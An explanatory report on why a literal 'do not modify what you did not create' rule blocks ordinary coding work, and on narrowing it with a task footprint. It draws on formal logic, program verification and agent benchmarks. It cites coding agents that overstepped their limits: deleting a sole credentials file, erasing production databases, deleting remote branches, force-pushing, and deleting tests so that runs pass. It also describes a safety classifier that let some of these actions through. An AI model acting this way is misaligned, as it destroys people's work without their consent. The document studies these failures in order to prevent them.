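# Why "do not modify what you did not create" over-protects in software tasks, and how to narrow it

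## What the rule says and why anyone would want it

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, is a language model that carries out programming tasks by running commands and editing files. After a user types a request in ordinary language, the agent reads files, runs commands, checks the output, makes edits and runs tests, repeating these steps until it judges the task finished. It usually works inside a repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history) and acts through a shell, the program that executes typed commands. The shell lets the agent do roughly what the person whose account it runs under can do, including rewriting a source file, deleting a colleague's branch or stopping a job on a shared cluster. In this report, "state" means anything an action can change, such as files, uncommitted edits, branches, databases,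 running jobs and cloud resources.

Most software projects keep their history with Git, a version-control program. A commit is a stored snapshot of the project that anyone can return to later. A branch is a named series of commits that can grow without disturbing other branches; Git's glossary calls its newest commit the tip. The working directory is the copy of the files on disk that people and agents edit. An uncommitted change is an edit there that has not been stored in a commit. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* also distinguishes tracked files, which Git already manages, from untracked files, which were not in the last snapshot and will not be stored until someone adds them. Teams usually share their work through a remote, a copy of the repository on a server, so a branch can exist on one person's laptop, on the server, or in both places.

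### What a request leaves out

When people ask for a change, they do not list everything that should stay the same. Somebody who writes "make the login page load faster" does not add that the payment code should still work, that the test database should keep its rows, and that a colleague's half-finished branch should stay where it is. Such a list could go on indefinitely, and nobody would think of most of the items until something went wrong.

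*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't say so, but expects the agent to keep active projects and files without backups. The paper's 205 simulated scenarios test unspoken requirements like these, and are modelled on phone automations rather than code. The best of the 16 models tested met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Everyday requests are probably easier than that figure suggests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

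*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this more directly for coding agents. Users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer the limits from context. The researchers built 76 pairs of test scenarios that were identical except that one version included a block of text stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code, running on the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in none of the scenarios with the block and in 17.1% of those without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the block and 15.8% without it. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, because the researchers picked these scenarios by hand, and the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set that varied several other things at once. It is easier to believe the direction of the effect, which is that agents mostly respect limits that are written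 down and overstep more often when they aren't.

The difficulty predates language models. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to express the effects of actions in formal logic. They found that a description of what an action changes does not establish what it leaves unchanged, and they named this the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two formulae, one for painting an object, which gives it a new colour, and one for moving it, which gives it a new position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. There is obviously now a blue object in the garden, but the formulae imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. To get the obvious answer, one has to add that moving preserves colour and that painting preserves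 position. With M kinds of action and N properties, almost M times N such additions are needed, each specifying that a kind of action leaves a property unchanged.

Logicians got around this by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. They call this default the common sense law of inertia. It was hard to formalise because classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, but that technical problem is now more or less solved. The wider question of which facts are relevant stayed open, and the answer depends on the task. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should attend to the cup if its job is to make tea, but to the bare shelf if its job is to clean the cupboard.

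*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) applies the problem from logic to assigning tasks. It points out that the designer of a reward function, the score a reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximise, has to specify both what to do and the much larger set of things not to do. Designers forget the larger part because the world already satisfies it; nobody thinks to mention a vase that is standing safely on the floor. (Writing formal program specifications involves the same burden, and many specifications include a "modifies clause", which lists the existing state a procedure may change.) The analogy is imperfect, because McCarthy and Hayes wanted to work out what *will* stay the same, whereas a user cares about what *should*. But a default seems the natural remedy in both cases.

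### The literal rule

The bluntest default for an agent is "do not modify or delete anything you did not create." Without exceptions, this is the literal rule, and it lets the agent freely change only what it has made itself. The rule fits in one sentence, covers any kind of state, and doesn't require the user to list anything. Vendors' actual rules are narrower, but some also refer to what the agent did or did not create. The arguments for the rule concern purpose, repair, and how hard a question the agent has to answer.

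What someone else made probably serves a purpose that the agent cannot see. Shah and colleagues argue that when people have been acting in an environment, its present state is already optimised for what they want. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room for some time, so the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works backwards from the present state to the preferences that would have produced it. In a small simulated room, it steered around the vase without being told to, though the test rooms were very simple and the researchers supplied the algorithm with the rules of each room and the features to look at. In a repository, the vase might be an odd configuration line that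 a nightly job needs in order to run.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar idea to measure how badly an AI system can perform. Baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what they can expect if events are statistically independent of their preferences. It is typically far lower, because a world arranged without regard to anyone's wishes lacks most of what people have built. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent moves outcomes from baseline value towards orthogonal value. In the paper's examples, this means undoing the benefits of past human activity. A robot that knocks over one vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

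Both arguments support only a presumption against modifying what the agent did not create. Repositories also contain dead code and forgotten scratch files, whose present state reflects neglect more than preference. Still, an agent that cannot tell the odd configuration line from a forgotten scratch file has some reason to leave both alone.

Losing what someone else made may be irreparable. An agent can usually recreate its own file in a few seconds, but it cannot reconstruct a colleague's uncommitted edits. According to Git's *Undoing Things*, committed work can almost always be recovered, even from deleted branches, while lost work that was never committed is "likely never to be seen again". In one scenario that Qu and colleagues built, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one, named .env.old, looks like trash but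 holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted it. They also cite two real incidents. In 2025, an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of a firm called PocketOS along with the backup on the same volume.

Authorship is only a rough guide to what people can repair. For example, a committed file that a colleague wrote is fairly safe to edit, because Git still has the old version.

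"Did I make this?" looks easier to answer than "would they mind?" because the agent may be able to check it against its own past commands. The second question depends on another person's wishes, and there is good evidence that models get it wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that reviews risky actions before Claude Code carries them out. The classifier was tested on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through, or about nine. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user said counted as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites history on the server. Nine misses are a thin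 basis for a general claim, though the pattern is what one would expect.

An agent can also be wrong about who created something. Anthropic's list of honest mistakes includes an agent taking someone else's branch for its own. So at this stage, the argument supports only the claim that authorship looks easier to judge.

### Old branches

An entry in Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour shows what the rule is for. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The engineers explain that their classifier is meant to block such a command because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

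A branch on a shared server may well be somebody's unfinished work, and its name and age do not show whether it is. The agent could have applied the literal rule just by noticing that it had made none of these branches, without working out what "old" meant or who might object.

"Irreversible" is a little strong, however. According to Git's *Remote Branches*, deleting a remote branch basically removes a pointer. The server generally keeps the data until its next garbage collection, a periodic purge of data that nothing points to any more, so an accidental deletion is often easy to recover from. But somebody has to notice the loss before then, and on a busy team the person who deleted the branch may not be the one who needs it.

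The literal rule would have stopped that command. It would also have stopped the agent from deleting the stale local branches that the user had made and presumably did want gone, so the agent could not have done any of what the user asked. Such a rule can fail in two ways. It over-protects when it blocks or delays a change the user wanted, and it under-protects when it allows a change the user would have refused. Both definitions depend on what the user wants, so allowing a deletion that does no lasting harm can still be under-protection, and an unnecessary request for permission is mild over-protection.

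A default against change protects things the agent has no evidence about, but it also blocks changes that people would welcome. Shah and colleagues show both effects in simulated rooms, where they compared an algorithm that infers what a person named Alice wants with two more cautious methods. One cautious method penalised any departure from the starting state, and the other penalised actions that put some states out of reach. In one room, Alice wants a battery-powered toy train to keep running, although the robot's task mentions only a purple door. Both cautious methods treated using up a battery as damage, and neither kept the train running. In another room, a vase stood well away from any path Alice would have taken, so the fact that it was intact gave no evidence of her wishes. The cautious methods spared the vase, while the inference algorithm sent the robot through it.

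Without exceptions, the rule interferes with the work a user asks a coding agent to do. Each exception allows more of that work but also gives the agent another way to make a mistake, and with enough exceptions it may no longer matter who created what. Can the rule be loose enough for ordinary programming and still stop an agent from deleting other people's branches?

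## Testing the literal rule on an ordinary coding task

Suppose a small company sends its invoices with a Python program. Customers in Japan see due dates that are a day too early, and a user asks the agent to fix this. The function that calculates the due date uses the time zone of the company's server instead of the customer's.

The agent starts by writing a throwaway script that reproduces the wrong date. It then gives the function a second argument, the customer's time zone. The code that prints the invoice calls this function and has to supply the new argument, so the agent edits that code too. An existing test still calls the function with one argument and now fails, so the agent updates it. The fix relies on a newer release of a time-zone library, and installing that release rewrites the lock file, which records the exact version of every library the project uses. The agent then adds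 a line to the team's customer changelog and deletes its throwaway script.

| Write | Who created the file | Under the literal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Create the scratch file | The agent | Allowed |
| Correct the function | A colleague | Forbidden |
| Edit the caller | A colleague | Forbidden |
| Update the existing test | A colleague | Forbidden |
| Rewrite the lock file | A package manager, run by a colleague | Forbidden |
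| Add a line to the changelog | The user | Forbidden |
| Delete the scratch file | The agent | Allowed |

The rule forbids five of the seven writes, and the two it allows leave the project unchanged. Those five would be forbidden even if the user had written all five existing files, because the rule depends only on whether the agent created them. The rule also forbids committing the work to an existing branch, since a commit moves the tip of a branch the agent did not create. A looser reading might protect existing lines rather than whole files, which would allow the changelog entry. The agent still could not fix the function, so the customers in Japan would still get the wrong date.

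### How typical the example is

Benchmarks for coding agents come with reference solutions, which give a fair picture of ordinary fixes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request with the patch (a list of lines to add and remove) that the project accepted in response. The average patch changes 32.8 lines, in 3.0 functions and 1.7 files. The average codebase has about 438,000 lines in 3,010 files, not counting tests, so the average fix alters less than one line in ten thousand. Some patches are much larger, up to 5,888 lines.

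These figures leave out changes to test files, which Jimenez and colleagues split from each original pull request into a separate patch. They kept only pull requests that changed test files, so each original change touched at least one file not included in these figures. They also dropped tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the solution created, because nobody could guess those names from the bug report. This selection favours edits to existing code.

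Newer benchmarks have larger patches, and the invoice bug is small by comparison. *SWE-Journey* (2026) recomputes the averages for several benchmarks, again without tests. The average patch is 1.25 files and 14 lines for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of the original; 5.07 files and 170 lines for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor; and 10.2 files and 768 lines for SWE-Journey's own tasks. Line counts vary a lot with the sample. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports an average of 361 lines for 25 selected tasks from SWE-bench Pro. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) draws its tasks from real users' sessions with agents, and in one of its two sets the median task modifies 8 files and 411 lines.

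Benchmark designers choose their tasks, which may not match what agents do in public projects. The *AIDev* (2026) dataset holds 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) examined 31,268 closed ones from the dataset's more popular projects. The median pull request changed 90 lines in three files, all in one directory. People's pull requests were similar, with a median of 88 lines in four files. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) examined only merged pull requests and likewise found that agents touch fewer files than people do, and that they also delete fewer lines.

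File counts do not show whether the files already existed, but other data help show this. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects 1.8 million changes that agents made with people and counts the separate regions each change edits. The median change edits 1.5 regions per file. A new file counts as a single region, so at least half of the changes edited some existing file in more than one place. *Agentic Much?* (2026) samples 790 commits by Claude Code, and the median commit modifies one existing file, adds one new file and deletes none. Documentation changed in 296 of these commits and configuration in 202, so side edits like the changelog line are also common. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,500 of 4,882 agent pull requests modified existing tests.

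An existing file may still be the agent's own work from an earlier step. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), 34 of the 69 tasks start from an empty or skeleton workspace, and the agent then keeps building on what it has written. One first step is to write a working PHP interpreter, for which the reference solution has about 37,000 lines of C. The literal rule would hardly interfere with these tasks, as long as the agent could tell that the code was its own. So the rule suits new projects fairly well but fails when the agent has to maintain old ones, as in the invoice bug and most of the benchmark tasks.

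### The obvious exception

Adding "unless the task needs it" to the rule, and letting the agent judge what the task needs, would permit all five forbidden edits but also nearly any other edit. An agent makes a change because it thinks the change will help with the task, so the rule would forbid little beyond changes the agent already considered pointless.

The user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" did need some branches deleted, and the agent had formed a view about which ones were old, so the exception would have allowed its command. It would also have allowed an agent to delete the .env.old file in Qu and colleagues' test, because deleting it looked like part of tidying the directory, even though the file held the only copy of some credentials. The literal rule was attractive because an agent could apply it without working out what the user wanted. With the exception, the agent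 has to work that out, so the rule no longer protects the user's work when the agent has misunderstood the request.

After the agent fixes the invoice bug, the old test fails, and the agent can make the test run succeed by either updating the test or deleting it. If it understands the task as "get the tests to pass", both seem to serve the goal. Agents do delete tests in ordinary work. In a small group of Java pull requests where the agents' test changes had not improved coverage, Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 added ones. Some of the deleted tests may have been obsolete, so the agents were not necessarily cheating, but a rule for agents still has to cover deletions during routine tasks.

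"Needs" is stricter than "helps", and a strict reading would at least stop an agent from reformatting a file it happened to open. But it would also block much of what the user would want. The invoice fix doesn't strictly need a changelog entry, since the date is correct without one. It may not need the edit to the caller either, because the function could look up the customer's time zone itself. A loose reading, however, allows the branch deletion. There may be a sensible reading in between, but the agent would have to find it with the same judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

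### Working around the rule

The agent could obey the literal rule by editing its own copy of the repository or a new branch, but the customers would keep getting the wrong date until somebody changed the original. Working on a copy is still a good way to work, and pull requests rely on it. It postpones the forbidden write and hands it to a person, who reviews the changes and decides whether to merge them. That review is more than a formality, since maintainers merged 76.8% of the closed agent pull requests that Pham and Ghaleb studied, against 82.8% of people's. Copies also suit files better than other kinds of state. An agent cannot make a private copy of a job that is already running on a shared cluster, and a copy of a live customer database may be very large and full of personal data.

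The agent could also leave the faulty function alone and write a correct one in a new file. But the caller would still use the faulty function, so the agent would have to edit the caller or swap the functions while the program runs. If the swap worked, the project would still contain two due-date functions, and the next programmer might well call the faulty one.

Agents already tend to duplicate code without any such rule. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) studied 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, and scored each by the greatest similarity between any of its new functions and an existing one. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. This is an indirect measure of duplication, and one project may not be typical. Duplication matters because somebody who later finds a bug in the original function may fix it there and miss the copy. Reviewers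 may not catch the problem early, since their comments in the study were, if anything, less negative about agents' code than about people's. A rule that allowed every addition and forbade every edit would presumably make the duplication worse.

The agent could also ask before every edit. For the invoice bug, this means five questions, and the user would almost certainly say yes to all of them because they asked for the fix. An average SWE-Journey task would take about ten questions. The agent has to wait for each answer, so the user cannot leave it to work alone, and people who approve a long run of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Some questions are also hard to answer well. A user who knows that the date is wrong may not know whether the lock file should change.

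### Treating the unknown as locked

It might be better to ask only a few, carefully chosen questions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a way to choose them when an agent knows what its actions will do but not which changes its user would mind. The paper describes the world as a set of features, such as the position of a box or the state of a carpet. A feature is free if the agent knows it may change it, locked if the agent knows it must not, and otherwise unknown. To be safe, the agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says they may be changed.

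In their example, a user asks a robot to turn off a switch at the far end of a building. The quickest route would dirty a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving boxes that might hold something fragile. The request implies that the robot may change its own position and the switch, but the robot doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, the doors or the boxes.

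The robot looks for the best plan that changes only free features. Mathematically, a plan gives a number x(s, a) for every state s and action a, which is how often the robot expects to take that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. If r(s, a) is the reward for doing so, the robot chooses the plan that maximises

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to two conditions. The numbers must be consistent with how actions lead from one state to the next, and x(s, a) must be zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Because of the second condition, no reward, however large, can justify dirtying the carpet without permission.

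There may be no plan that meets these conditions and still does the job. For example, the agent can't fix the invoice bug if it treats every existing file as locked. Even when a safe plan exists, it may be needlessly slow. So the robot has to ask, but Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown feature as "unbearably tedious to the user".

Instead, the robot first works out which features are worth asking about. It plans as if it were free to change every unknown feature, and finds that this plan would dirty the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet locked, and gets a route that moves a box and opens a door. It keeps replanning with different combinations of these features locked until no new ones turn up. Another box and another door never appear in any of the plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. Likewise, an agent fixing the invoice bug need not ask about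 the company's login page.

The user may be willing to answer questions about only a few features, say k. For each set of k features, the robot works out the maximum regret, which is the most it could have gained by asking about a different set, across all the wishes the user might have. It then picks the set with the smallest maximum regret.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) study a robot that knows of no safe plan at the start. A robot can always avoid side effects by staying where it is, so they require it to reach its goal. An agent that obeys the literal rule and leaves the invoice bug alone is likewise safe but useless. The robot then aims to ask as few questions as possible before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

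The order of the questions matters. In one of their examples, there are two routes to the goal, one that changes features 1 and 2 and one that changes features 1 and 3. There is a 50% chance that the user will permit a change to feature 1, and a 60% chance for each of the others. If the robot first asks about a feature the user is most likely to let it change, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with feature 1, it needs 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. In the invoice example, the function corresponds to feature 1, because if the user won't let the agent change it, there is little point in asking about the lock file.

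*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) groups both earlier papers with methods that constrain what an agent may do, and instead proposes learning from the user's feedback and reshaping the environment. Giving a coding agent its own copy of the repository could count as reshaping its environment.

These methods assume that the agent has a complete model of its world and a list of features that the user also understands. A coding agent has neither, and it may not learn that the lock file has to change until the package manager changes it. Still, the approach of Zhang and colleagues suggests a way to resolve the difficulty with "unless the task needs it". In their model, what the user has asked for or agreed to determines which features are free to change. The agent's belief that a change would be useful is a reason to ask the user, but not permission to make it.

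### How human teams handle it

Programmers had conventions for who may change whose code long before coding agents existed. Martin Fowler's *Code Ownership* (2006) describes three. Under strong ownership, each part of the code belongs to one developer, and nobody else may change it. Under weak ownership, each part still has an owner, but other developers may change it, though it is polite to talk to the owner before making a substantial change. Under collective ownership, the code belongs to the whole team, and any member may change any of it.

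Strong ownership is the closest to the literal rule but considerably milder. Under strong ownership, each part of the code has somebody who may edit it, whereas under the literal rule an agent new to a repository may edit none of the existing code. Even so, Fowler dislikes strong ownership because developers often need small changes to other people's code, and waiting for them causes delays. His example is renaming a function that other people's code uses, which modern tools can do safely but which means editing files that belong to several owners. Developers who can't get a change quickly enough also copy the other person's code into their own part and change it there, intending to sort out the mess later. An agent that added new files to avoid editing old ones would leave the same mess.

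Collective ownership, by contrast, looks a lot like the exception for whatever the task needs. According to *The Art of Agile Development*, a guide for software teams, anyone can make "necessary changes anywhere". Some teams work well this way, so leaving the judgement to whoever is doing the task can work. But the guide also says that people working on unfamiliar code should ask the local expert to join them and rely on the project's tests to catch mistakes.

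Tests can miss many of an agent's mistakes. Dipongkor and colleagues found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java projects, and only 27.0% in Python projects. The tests for an invoice program also would not reveal that a colleague's branch had disappeared from the server.

Fowler thinks weak and collective ownership work about equally well, and the choice depends on the team. In *Shifting To Code Ownership* (2006), he recounts how a colleague moved a team from collective to weak ownership because a couple of developers had been undisciplined. The team assigned somebody to watch over each part of the code, but everyone could still edit all of it. This is a single anecdote, but the remedy seems sensible for agents too.

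Many projects now write a similar arrangement into a code-owner file. GitHub's version, CODEOWNERS, lists parts of the repository and the people responsible for them. When a pull request changes one of those parts, GitHub asks the owner to review it, and a project can block the merge until the owner approves. Anyone may still propose the edit, so an agent could make all five of its invoice edits on a separate branch, and the owners would see them before they reached customers. But the arrangement covers only changes that arrive as pull requests. If an agent has permission to delete a branch on the server or empty a database table, its command takes effect immediately, without a code owner's review.

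## Defining the task's footprint

Programmers who prove their code correct have long needed an exception like the one the invoice bug requires. They list the existing things a procedure may change in a modifies clause, a line in the procedure's specification, so that a computer can check that the procedure changes no others.

### How a modifies clause works

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification before anyone runs it. In the example below, a method (a procedure that can change state) postpones an invoice and drafts a second one:

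```
class Invoice {
  var dueDay: int
  var total: int
}

method Postpone(inv: Invoice, days: int) returns (draft: Invoice)
  modifies inv`dueDay
{
  inv.dueDay := inv.dueDay + days;  // accepted: the clause lists this field
  draft := new Invoice;
  draft.total := inv.total;         // accepted: the method just created draft
  inv.total := 0;                   // rejected: neither listed nor new
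}
```

The clause lets the method change one field of the invoice it receives, the due day. The method may also change the draft, which the clause doesn't mention, because a method may always change objects it has newly allocated (created in memory). The last line breaks the specification because the original invoice existed before the method ran and the clause doesn't list its total.

If a method has no modifies clause, Dafny treats the list as empty, so the method may change only what it has created itself, which is the literal rule "do not modify what you did not create". Writing to a field that isn't on the list is an error even if the method writes the value that was already there or restores the old value afterwards. Reading is unrestricted by default.

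OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against similar specifications, has the opposite default, so a method without a clause may change everything. Its tutorial illustrates the problem with a test that sets two counters to zero and calls a method that adds one to the first. OpenJML cannot then prove that the second counter is still zero, because the method's specification doesn't rule out a change to it. Adding a one-line clause that lists only the first counter solves this small instance of the frame problem.

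A user who types a one-line request to a coding agent has not written a clause, and neither default suits them.

### The formula

Let W be the set of everything the agent changes during a task. Let F be the footprint, the existing state that the task permits the agent to change, and let N be the fresh state, which the agent's actions created during the task.

Kassios (2011), in *The dynamic frames theory*, defines permission to change something by what has to stay the same. Let U be everything that exists when a procedure starts. A procedure with licence to change F must preserve everything in U that is not in F. So whatever it does change was either in F or did not exist at the start. If the procedure is the only thing running, anything it changes that did not exist at the start is something it made, and therefore belongs to N. This gives

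W ⊆ F ∪ N,

which means that everything the agent changes is in the footprint, or fresh, or both. With an empty footprint, the formula shrinks to W ⊆ N, the literal rule.

In a shared repository, a colleague may add a file while the agent is working. That file is in neither F nor N, so the agent has to leave it alone.

For the invoice bug, the scratch file is in N. If F contains the five existing files that the fix alters, the formula allows the whole fix. If the agent also reformats the login page, it breaks the rule, because the login page is in neither set. Under the narrowed rule, the agent must not change state it did not create if that state is outside the footprint, unless the user has named it. The formula needs no third term for this exception, because anything the user names as something to change joins F.

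F permits changes but doesn't require the agent to finish the job, so the agent could satisfy the formula by doing nothing. Somebody still has to check separately that the invoices now show the right date.

### What people can then ignore

A footprint is useful mainly because it tells people what they need not check again. Separation logic, a system for reasoning about programs that alter data in memory, captures this in the frame rule. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the command C runs, then Q is true when it finishes. The symbol ∗ means "and separately": P ∗ R is true when memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other. The rule is:

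if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

In other words, once somebody has proved what C does to its own part of memory, any fact R about a separate part survives, provided that C does not modify variables mentioned in R. Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*, a set of course notes, gives a small instance. Write x ↦ 0 for "the memory cell at address x holds 0", and [x] := 2 for the command that stores 2 there. From

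{x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}

the rule gives

{y ↦ 0 ∗ x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {y ↦ 0 ∗ x ↦ 2}.

The cell at y still holds 0, and nobody had to mention y when describing the command.

O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, calls the memory cells that a piece of code touches its footprint. This is slightly broader than the sense used here because it includes cells the code only reads. His example is a procedure that deletes a tree of linked records by deleting the left branch, then the right branch, then the root. The proof for each branch involves only the records in that branch, and the frame rule guarantees that the other branch is unchanged. Without the rule, the specification of a deletion would also have to describe everything the deletion leaves unchanged.

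Kassios proves a similar result for footprints. If a value depends only on a region g that does not overlap the footprint, the value is the same afterwards. In the invoice example, if the login page depends on none of the five edited files, it works as before and nobody has to retest it. But the lock file is one of the five, so if the login page uses the same time-zone library, the library's new release affects the page even though the agent never opened it.

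Separation can also fail because one thing has two names. If x and y were the same cell, storing 2 at x would also change what y holds, which is why the rule needs ∗ and not an ordinary "and". Repositories have the same problem with symbolic links, which look like files or folders but point to others elsewhere. A help page for Dafny users describes a related case, in which a program creates an object that holds an array and then tries to change the array. The verifier rejects the change because the object is new but the array might not be. The code that built the object could have stored an existing array in it. The programmer has to add a promise that the array is fresh, which the verifier then checks. Similarly, an agent that creates a folder and puts a link to a colleague's data in it has created the folder and the link, but not the data.

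### How a footprint may grow

A footprint fixed at the start would soon be awkward. When a program inserts an item into a list, the list gains a new record, and later operations on the list have to be able to change that record. Kassios therefore uses dynamic frames, footprints that can vary as the program runs. If f is the footprint before a step and f′ the footprint after it, the usual condition is

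f′ ⊆ f ∪ Unused,

where Unused is all the memory that nothing occupied before the step. The footprint can grow, but only by fresh state. Two lists that start out separate then stay separate, because neither can absorb the other's records. The condition also holds up over many steps. If every step stays within the current footprint, and the footprint has grown only by fresh state, the whole sequence changes nothing outside the original footprint except what it created along the way.

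That result matters for agents because they take many steps. An agent may open one file, edit a second file that depends on it, and then discover a third. Each extension of the footprint looks reasonable, but together they can take the agent far beyond the request. Under Kassios's condition, the agent could add files it created to the footprint as it worked, but any existing file would have to be in the footprint from the start.

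The theory allows exceptions to this. One of Kassios's examples is a method that joins two lists, so that the first list ends up containing the second list's records. This is allowed because the method's specification gives it permission to modify both lists before it runs. The equivalent for an agent is to ask the user before adding an existing file to the task's footprint.

The wording of a footprint can also allow it to change during the task. OpenJML evaluates the expressions in a clause as they stand before the method runs, so that callers can understand the possible effects in advance. If a clause lists "element i of the array", the method cannot change i and then write to a different element. Similarly, if an agent's footprint is "every file that mentions the customer's time zone", the agent should list those files before it starts editing. Otherwise, it could bring any file into the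 footprint by adding a mention to it.

### Four ways to guess a footprint

Users rarely write down F, so the agent works with a guess, G. Agents overstep more often when nobody states the scope of a task. The agent may under-protect anything in G that is not in F, and it over-protects anything in F that is missing from G, so a bad guess can cause both errors at once.

Take the request "rename the field `due` in invoice.py to `due_date`". The user starts the agent in a folder called billing, which has 240 files. A complete rename alters 12 existing files:

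- invoice.py, which defines the field
- six other code files and three tests that use it
- a configuration file that lists the field by name for the accountants' spreadsheet
- an email template in a neighbouring folder

The counts in this example are invented, but they show how differently four plausible guesses behave.

| Footprint set by | Files in it | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
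| What the user names | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| The working directory | 240 | 229 | 1 |
| Files reached by dependency | 25 | 15 | 2 |
| A plan the user approves | 13 | 2 | 1 |

**What the user names.** The user named one file, but if the agent changes only that file, the rest of the program still looks for a field called `due` and breaks. This footprint works when the user names everything that should change, as in "delete the branch old-login", but most maintenance isn't like that. Sometimes the user names a file and leaves the agent to work out which others to change. For example, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents that exceed their instructions, includes a prompt to add a function to a particular file and "modify relevant files to ensure valid dependencies".

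The zero in the table also makes the footprint look slightly better than it is, because a named file can contain a lot that the user did not mean to include. In another case from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, an agent correctly completed a missing function but also rewrote existing documentation. A footprint made of whole files would have allowed this, whereas a Dafny clause can name a single field. The benchmark also treats creating a small test file to check the agent's work as misbehaviour, while W ⊆ F ∪ N allows it because the file is fresh. A user may not want the file left behind, but creating it damages nothing that existed before.

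**The working directory** is the easiest footprint to enforce, since a program can compare the path of each write with the folder's path. But it allows far too much. The billing folder contains 229 files unrelated to the rename, perhaps including a colleague's uncommitted edits. In the tidying test by Qu and colleagues, all five files were in the folder the user wanted tidied, so this footprint would have allowed the agent to delete the only copy of the credentials. It also excludes the email template, which the user would want changed, and it is unclear how it applies to state that isn't a file in any folder, such as a running job or a database on a server.

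**Files reached by dependency.** A program can build a graph of how the parts of a codebase use one another and follow it outwards from the named file. *TDAD* (2026), a tool that picks out the tests an agent's change may affect, records function calls, file imports, class inheritance and test coverage. In the rename example, 24 files import invoice.py, but only nine of them use the field. The graph misses the configuration file and the email template because both contain the field's name only as text.

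A rename is a fairly easy case, since modern programming tools can find most uses of a name. Predicting what else has to change after a bug fix is much harder. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) labels 1,931 changed pieces of code from 263 commits in 22 Java projects, separating changes that fixed the reported bug from changes that became necessary as a consequence. It combines a dependency analysis with a language model to predict the consequences. The best version reached an F1 score of 29% or 33%, depending on how strictly names were matched. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real consequences found, and a perfect score is 100%.) The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current one would probably do better. But part of the difficulty comes from the code, because some changes that belong together have no structural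 link that a dependency analysis could follow.

Following more links would catch more of a change's consequences but also include more unrelated code. Stengg and colleagues mention an older tool, Chianti, which flagged an average of 52% of one program's unit tests as possibly affected by a change. A footprint that large would hardly restrict the agent.

A definition of the footprint also has to follow dependencies in the right direction. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels an edit as extra if it is neither "mechanically required" by the function the agent had to write nor also made by the human developer. An edit is mechanically required if it supplies something the function uses, such as an import, a helper function or a type definition. This is a sensible test for new code, but it follows dependencies only from the function to what it relies on. Renaming a field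 requires changes to the files that rely on the field. Without the human developer's version for comparison, the test would label most of a correct rename as extra.

**A plan the user approves** can define the task's footprint. The agent explores first, lists the files it intends to change, and waits for approval. In the example, it follows the imports and searches code and templates for the field's name, so it finds the email template. But it doesn't search configuration files, so it misses the one that needs changing. It also proposes renaming a similar field on subscriptions "for consistency", which adds two files. The user approves all 13 files, perhaps without noticing the extra two, and almost certainly without noticing that the configuration file is missing, since a missing item is harder to spot than an unnecessary one.

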